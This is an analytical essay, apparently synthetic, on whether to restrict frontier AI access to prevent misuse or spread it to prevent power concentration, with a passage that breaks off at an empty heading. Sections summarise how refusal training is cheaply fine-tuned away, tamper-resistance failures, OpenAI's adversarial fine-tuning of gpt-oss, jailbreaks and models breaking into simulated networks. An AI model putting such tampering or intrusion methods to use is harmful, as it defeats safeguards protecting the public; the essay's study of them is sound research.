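# Restricting access to AI to prevent misuse, or spreading it to prevent concentration of power

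## What are the two worries, and why do their remedies conflict?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who should have access to the most capable systems. Many fear misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, such as an attack with an engineered virus or a attack on a country's computer networks. They tend to favour nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Others fear power concentration, in which a small group gains control over everyone else and courts, elections, rivals or the public can no longer check it. They tend to want capability spread widely, and some also favour defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people without needing a central authority. The two remedies conflict because each can add to the other group's fear.

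### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, the argument became a public quarrel over open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and use them to run or alter the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. That month Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of US frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The US government was weighing sanctions against Chinese developers that it suspected of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

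On 24 July a group of companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, counted 25 initial signatories and noted that none sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on the list by 2 August.

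Most of the signatories' case is economic. They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers and among sellers of chips and cloud computing, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of published weights and altered versions are hard to trace. But they hold that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They also deny that closed models are safe by default, since intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. In their view, relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. The signatories therefore ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, widen access to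 computing power, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction.

Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls the ones without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would do little except shield US developers from competition, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

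Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. That danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second fear is that models will be misused for cyber or biological attacks or will have serious alignment problems, and he thinks open weights from any country may carry more of this risk than closed models. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

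Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. Both sides want targeted legal and commercial rules for distillation, although the signatories mainly want to protect the technique and Amodei mainly wants to stop its abuse. They disagree about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories expect openness to help defenders, and Amodei thinks the opposite at least as likely. They also disagree about timing, since the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter. In early August the Trump administration reportedly exempted US companies' open-weight models from its voluntary review of frontier models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier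 model review*). By mid-October Washington had imposed no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, and one could say something similar of chipmakers and cloud companies that profit when more organisations run their own models. A month before the letter, Asawa and Gonzalez had pointed out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the frontier developers know most about what their models can do, but also stand to gain from rules that limit competition. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it does not make the warnings false.

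### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes between accidents, misuse and structural risk. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse occurs when a person uses the technology for a harmful purpose. Structural risk arises from the way AI changes incentives and the balance of power, and it can exist even when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. The paper's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one prominent interpretation helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed.

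They distinguish the risks by what would have to change to prevent them. Preventing misuse requires changing a malicious person's motives or access, while preventing an accident requires making an engineer more careful or competent. With a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour barely reduces the danger. One of their examples is monopoly. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, large companies pull ahead of smaller ones without anyone breaking a rule.

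Power concentration is a structural risk on this scheme, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise places it with "systemic" risks, apart from misuse. But the boundary is not clean, since Amodei writes of "misuse for seizing power" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and a coup certainly has culprits. Both descriptions are probably right at different stages, with technology and markets first shifting the balance of power and somebody then exploiting the shift. The classification matters because it affects which remedies work. Denying access to a model removes a terrorist's means, but does nothing about a company or government that owns the model and decides who else may have it.

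Concentration of power is also not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction would fail.

Experts rate the two dangers about equally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Assuming no new countermeasures, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power. With pragmatic countermeasures, the figures fell to 12% and 11%. The experts also chose these two risks most often when each named three top concerns out of 24. These estimates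 are opinions, and the threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss above $100 billion was enough. The power category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much for the study to support ranking one worry above the other.

### The ladder of release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the scale into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar list with newer examples. The table combines the two lists.

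| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Staged release | Use limited versions first and fuller ones later | GPT-2 (OpenAI), four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's own application | Midjourney |
| Access through an API, a channel for requests from other software | Build the model into their own products, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
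| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model on their own machines | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Fully open | The same, with the training data and code as well | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release is a schedule for moving up the ladder, with pauses to watch for harm. It can fail, as when the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access. The hosted and API levels together make up structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service while its weights stay with the developer.

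The largest step is releasing the weights for download, because the developer then loses control of the safeguards meant to stop harmful use: refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks. A developer that runs the service can enforce and update these safeguards, but someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and weaken the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models decentralise power and help safety research, but that anyone can trivially disable their external safeguards.

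How much a release matters depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A weak model adds little, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that small additions can accumulate over many releases. Advanced open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to the Singapore document. That lag limits the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

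### The same formula, read from two sides

A small calculation shows why the remedies conflict. Suppose that *n* people or organisations hold a model, and that each independently has probability *p* of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that nobody misuses it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the risk is 0.1% with a thousand holders and about 63% with a million, even though each holder is no more likely to misuse the model.

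Now suppose one holder tries to seize power, and each equally strong rival independently has a 50% chance of blocking the attempt. The chance that nobody blocks it is 50% with one rival and about 3% (one half to the fifth power) with five.

In both cases the formula multiplies each party's chance of doing nothing, so the product shrinks as parties are added. Adding parties therefore makes misuse more likely, since avoiding it requires that no one misuse AI, but it makes a seizure of power less likely to succeed, since that requires that no one resist.

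The probabilities are invented, so the direction matters more than the values, and three assumptions carry much of the weight:

- **One misuser is enough.** This is plausible for a contagious pathogen, and it is what Amodei has in mind when he writes in his essay that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". It is less plausible for most cyberattacks, from which victims can recover. If a catastrophe needed two separate misusers, the risk with a million holders would be 26%.
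- **One rival is enough.** If at least two of the five rivals had to resist, the chance of failure would rise from 3% to 19%.
- **Everyone acts independently.** Five rivals that depend on one chip supplier, or answer to one government, may all give way together. In the extreme case they count as a single rival, and the chance that nobody blocks the seizure is back at 50%.

*p* could also rise. Amodei argues that few people have so far had both the ability and the motive to make a biological weapon, because anyone skilled enough usually has a career and much to lose. A model that supplies the skill would raise *p* for everyone who has only the motive.

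Taken literally, the arithmetic implies that both risks are low with an intermediate number of holders. If there are eleven and one tries to seize power, there is a 0.1% chance that none of the other ten blocks it, and the risk of misuse is about 0.001%. Such a multipolar world, with several actors of comparable power and no dominant one, would seem to answer both worries. But publishing a model's weights makes it available to everyone at once, not just to eleven holders. And if somebody selects the eleven, they may well share interests, while everyone outside the group depends on their restraint.

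Asawa and Gonzalez point out that releasing only weak open models avoids the safety problem but leaves the consolidation of power unresolved. I think the two remedies conflict mainly because a model has to be roughly as strong as those it is meant to counterbalance, and a model that strong is also useful to attackers.

Researchers had noticed the trade-off by 2019, when *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* listed growing power concentration among the downsides of withholding research to prevent misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made the same point about AI systems themselves, noting that restricting powerful ones to a few parties might reduce terrorism but also worsen inequalities of power.

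### Four questions inside "open or closed"

Much of the public argument treats as one choice what are really four.

Disputes about open-weight models are literally about who may download the weights, but people who are allowed to download a model can't necessarily run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers.

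Permission to use a model is separate from access to its weights, since a closed model can serve millions of people who have no access to the weights. If safeguards cut each user's probability of catastrophic misuse to one in ten million, the risk from a million users would be about 10%, compared with the earlier figure of 63%. Developers can also give chosen defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others, which is called differential access. An organisation approved in this way is called a trusted partner. All these users benefit, but whoever runs the service can cut them off.

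If access is restricted, someone has to decide who gets it. Solaiman observes that a developer that chooses its users keeps making critical decisions that contribute to the concentration of power. Having a government approve users instead would move that power without dispersing it. The 2019 paper on synthetic media suggested standard release practices, perhaps managed by outside bodies, to limit misuse without strengthening a few research groups. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the research literature, the central disagreement is about how much centralised control over AI is justified.

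Finally, some models remain unreleased. At the far end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists. Amodei wrote in his July reply that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and handed only to China's army and security ministry. The same reasoning applies to any company or government. The signatories of the July letter do not discuss such models, and Amodei's proposed tests take place before release, so a model that is never released could escape them.

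## What control is lost when a model's weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the safeguards. It also can no longer revoke access or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The table compares six kinds of control.

| Control | While the developer hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
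|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model declines the requests it learned to decline | It still does so by default, until someone trains the refusals away |
| Filter | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters |
| Monitor | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what private copies are doing |
| Identify users | The developer can check identities and close accounts | A download site can check the first recipient, but not the people who get copies later |
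| Patch | One fix reaches every user | Each user chooses whether to install the fix |
| Withdraw | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a real barrier for casual users, but determined ones can find copies elsewhere. A developer therefore cannot reverse a decision to publish a model, though it can still publish one it has kept closed. Publication can also make other companies' products less secure, because attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

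People who fear concentrated power have reason to welcome the loss of control described in the last row of the table. If nobody can withdraw a model, no company or government can take it away from the people who rely on it.

### Why trained refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It changes when the model will answer, but leaves most of what it knows in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Further fine-tuning can alter the wrapper with little data, because it only has to change the model's behavior, not teach it a new subject. A business can even weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes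 a model on harmless material.

Removing a model's safety training is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team did it to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (weights) to nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

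A model's size offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). But one capable team can alter a model and upload it where people who couldn't have made the change themselves can download it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with requests for help with an attack, but it may still lack the ability to help. OpenAI examined both compliance and ability before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

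They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, some of it on finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

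The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with modest tuning it kept its general abilities. On OpenAI's biology benchmarks, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and scored below it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on one test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median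 expert, who got 42%.

The cyber version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole operation, every model scored 0% without hints. Fine-tuning helped little here, partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early.

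OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the model stayed below its High threshold and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the testing, and the company acted on 11.

The exercise was more demanding than checking whether the released version refuses, but it had clear limits. The team used fairly simple tools and small specialist datasets, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data, so the results could understate the danger. But the team also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, which probably made gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it was.

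More importantly, the refusals had failed completely, so OpenAI's defense of the release rested on the model's limited capability. That defense would not justify releasing a more capable successor. Wallace and colleagues warn that, if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold, and that marginal risks can add up over a series of releases.

It has also become harder to show that a model is not dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

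### Can a developer build safety into the weights?

If a model's refusals can easily be removed to expose dangerous knowledge, one answer is to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of words linked to hazardous biology. The simplest version discarded all of these, a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. In a more selective version, used for the last part of training, a small classifier read the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

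The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtering held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning didn't undo the effect of filtering either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

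The filtering had a large gap, however, because a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it the relevant scientific abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material, helped against this. No combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

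O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much for anyone already equipped to do 100. They think good data may be the scarcer resource, since the test and datasets they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense would be an obstacle for an amateur but hardly for a state.

How thoroughly a developer filters training data also matters. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data was not cut this way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size. It tested models only up to about 7 billion parameters, and it advises against using filtering as the only safeguard.

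Tamper-resistant training leaves the model's knowledge in place, but the developer tries to make its refusals so hard to remove that doing so takes almost as much effort as training a new model. So far this has worked much less well than its inventors hoped. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of such defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers broke the best of them within several hundred. The 21 models Hossain and colleagues tested included five versions of Llama 3 with defences of this general kind, and the defences failed in all five.

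The newest proposal is to collect dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, add a small module to the network for each sensitive field. The virology module, for example, always learns from virology text, while the shared core learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of the specialised ability. One training run can therefore yield many versions of a model, whereas filtering the training data needs a separate run for each.

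The researchers scored each removal by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text in a given field equally well. An ideal removal would score 0, but real ones score well above that because general skill with language helps in every field. In models of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the method did nearly as well as filtering. When only half of the training data carried labels, it did much better than filtering, scoring 0.60 against 0.85. A filter misses sensitive text that has no label, so the core model learns from it. With this method, that knowledge seems to have gathered mostly in the module that already specialised in the subject.

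This is promising but early. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team also tested only a mild attack, trying to restore the missing ability with about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Some knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly, because the same biology underlies vaccines and weapons.

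A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the complete model for approved users. That would reduce misuse, but it would leave whoever has the modules with an advantage in the fields where others may most want to counter their power, such as cybersecurity.

### What the risk frameworks recommend

Since none of these safeguards is reliable alone, most current advice focuses on the decision to publish. The *International AI Safety Report* says that before releasing open-weight models, developers should run the same risk tests they use for closed ones, and further tests that account for malicious fine-tuning. It also suggests giving auditors full access before release, releasing models in stages, and setting rules for hosting sites to remove versions modified for harm. It does not settle who should be accountable when someone other than the developer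 alters a model and causes damage.

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is more specific. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes frontier models and so has a stake in keeping publication possible. The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and fit for full release, only if the risk stays acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. In the yellow zone, the developer should not publish the model in full but release it in stages, give access to vetted researchers or host it. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

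They also argue that an open-weight model should be considered dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because publishing the weights gives every kind of attacker access at once. That level depends partly on society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later.

Z.AI has tried the yellow-zone approach with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it let selected security partners examine the model first, citing its potential for misuse. It then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this only delays the loss of control. Its value depends on what the developer learns and what defenders fix in the meantime, and on whether the developer would really withhold the weights if the results were bad.

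The framework sets no numerical limit that would stop a release. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter, tying release to concrete, testable criteria and holding that a developer must not publish a model that cannot be released safely. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

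### Closed models leak too

Keeping the weights private does not guarantee control either. Users can jailbreak a hosted model by wording requests to get past its safeguards. A jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 led to a dispute in June 2026. Developers have made progress against jailbreaks, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites a team that removed a model's safety training this way.

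Thieves could also take unpublished weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Stolen models would tend to be stronger than published ones, because closed models are on average more capable.

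Other failures may go unseen, as the signatories of the July letter warned. Outsiders who can only send requests to a model cannot inspect its internal workings or check all of its developer's claims about it. Publishing the weights lets many more people look for flaws, though they may not find them.

Some of these failures are easier to undo than others. After a jailbreak, the developer can close the gap for all users and ban the account, though it cannot recall an answer the attacker has already saved. Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recovered. The thief may have good reason not to share them, which would limit how many people could misuse them but give one criminal group or government a capability that the public lacks. The developer can in principle repair an undetected flaw in a hosted model, but the flaw can persist until the developer notices it. Outsiders may find the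 flaw sooner in an open-weight model, but old copies will still contain it after the developer publishes a fix. Hosting therefore keeps most mistakes correctable, if the developer notices them and wants to correct them.

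## How strong is the case for restricting access?

The case for restriction has four steps:

1. Some capabilities let one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Among the many people who might get such a capability, a few would use it.
3. Defenders cannot always stop the attack or limit the damage in time.
4. Society therefore has to keep the number of holders small.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the attacker could not get equally good help elsewhere. Any of these claims can be true of some capabilities but not others, so the argument has to be tested separately for biology, computer intrusion and everything else a model can do.

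### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stay silent without telling them why. Closing a country's physics departments would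 not stop scientists abroad from rediscovering the method, and a ban on glass would still leave pieces of it everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, some by extortionists or nihilists and some by people who just wanted to see what would happen.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation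 even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be to threaten civilisation, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, as evidence that some groups would try.

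He also explains why half-measures achieve little. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or a thousand. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers helps only when the number needed falls in the narrow band between the new total and the old. The same logic applies to access. On a range of four tenfold steps, halving the number of people who hold a capability removes about 8% of the risk, and cutting it tenfold removes about a quarter. Removing most of the risk would take a cut of more than a hundredfold.

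Bostrom does not think restricting access is a general solution. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, and controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available. Restrictions can still help against particular threats. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines. He looks to strong global governance and preventive policing for general protection. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

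He warns that such surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress permanently. Taken to this extreme, preventing misuse could therefore create the concentration of power that others fear. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

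### Nonproliferation for AI

Frontier AI is easier to restrict than glass and batteries, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds on this fact. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation part is about keeping AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Other parts cover national competitiveness and deterrence between states.

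Proponents of restricting access would base it on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license exports of advanced chips, pursue smugglers and track the chips much as they track fissile material. Developers would guard model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, and use safeguards and identity checks to stop customers from carrying out attacks with hosted models.

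The comparison with fissile material holds better for training a model than for using one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone who has the weights can easily copy them, which is impossible with uranium. Tracking chips therefore does little to control a model that is already available for download. The scheme also leaves the capability with the states and companies that have it, and relies on deterrence to restrain the states.

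### Do models help people make biological weapons?

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that AI gave novices little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

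Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The group with models did get further. Of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, 21 were reached by a larger share of that group than of the other. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For one task, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

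This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks, and the models are now more than a year old.

Models help novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they averaged 28% with a model and 5% without. A novice with a model can apparently answer many more questions about an experiment without being much better at carrying it out.

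Planning an attack lies somewhere between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with little relevant education planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had a search engine, another had a model from the start, and a third drafted its plans without the model and revised them with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with a model's help earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which develops models. The paper also cites a trial by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks.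 Access to a language model did not significantly change how viable the plans were, but the models in that trial dated from the summer of 2023.

None of these trials tested trained biologists, who may be more worrying users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Hands-on skill may also matter less in future. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading AI agents matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a procedure that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

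The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

### The hardest simulated network

The evidence on computer intrusion is much stronger. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range imitates a company network whose design has been through a security review, and the institute did not deliberately add a way in.

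Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the Zero Energy network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that it was only in April that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

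The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do with an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards are easy to remove.

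Other tests suggest that the models' abilities are still limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" class. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

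### AI in real attacks

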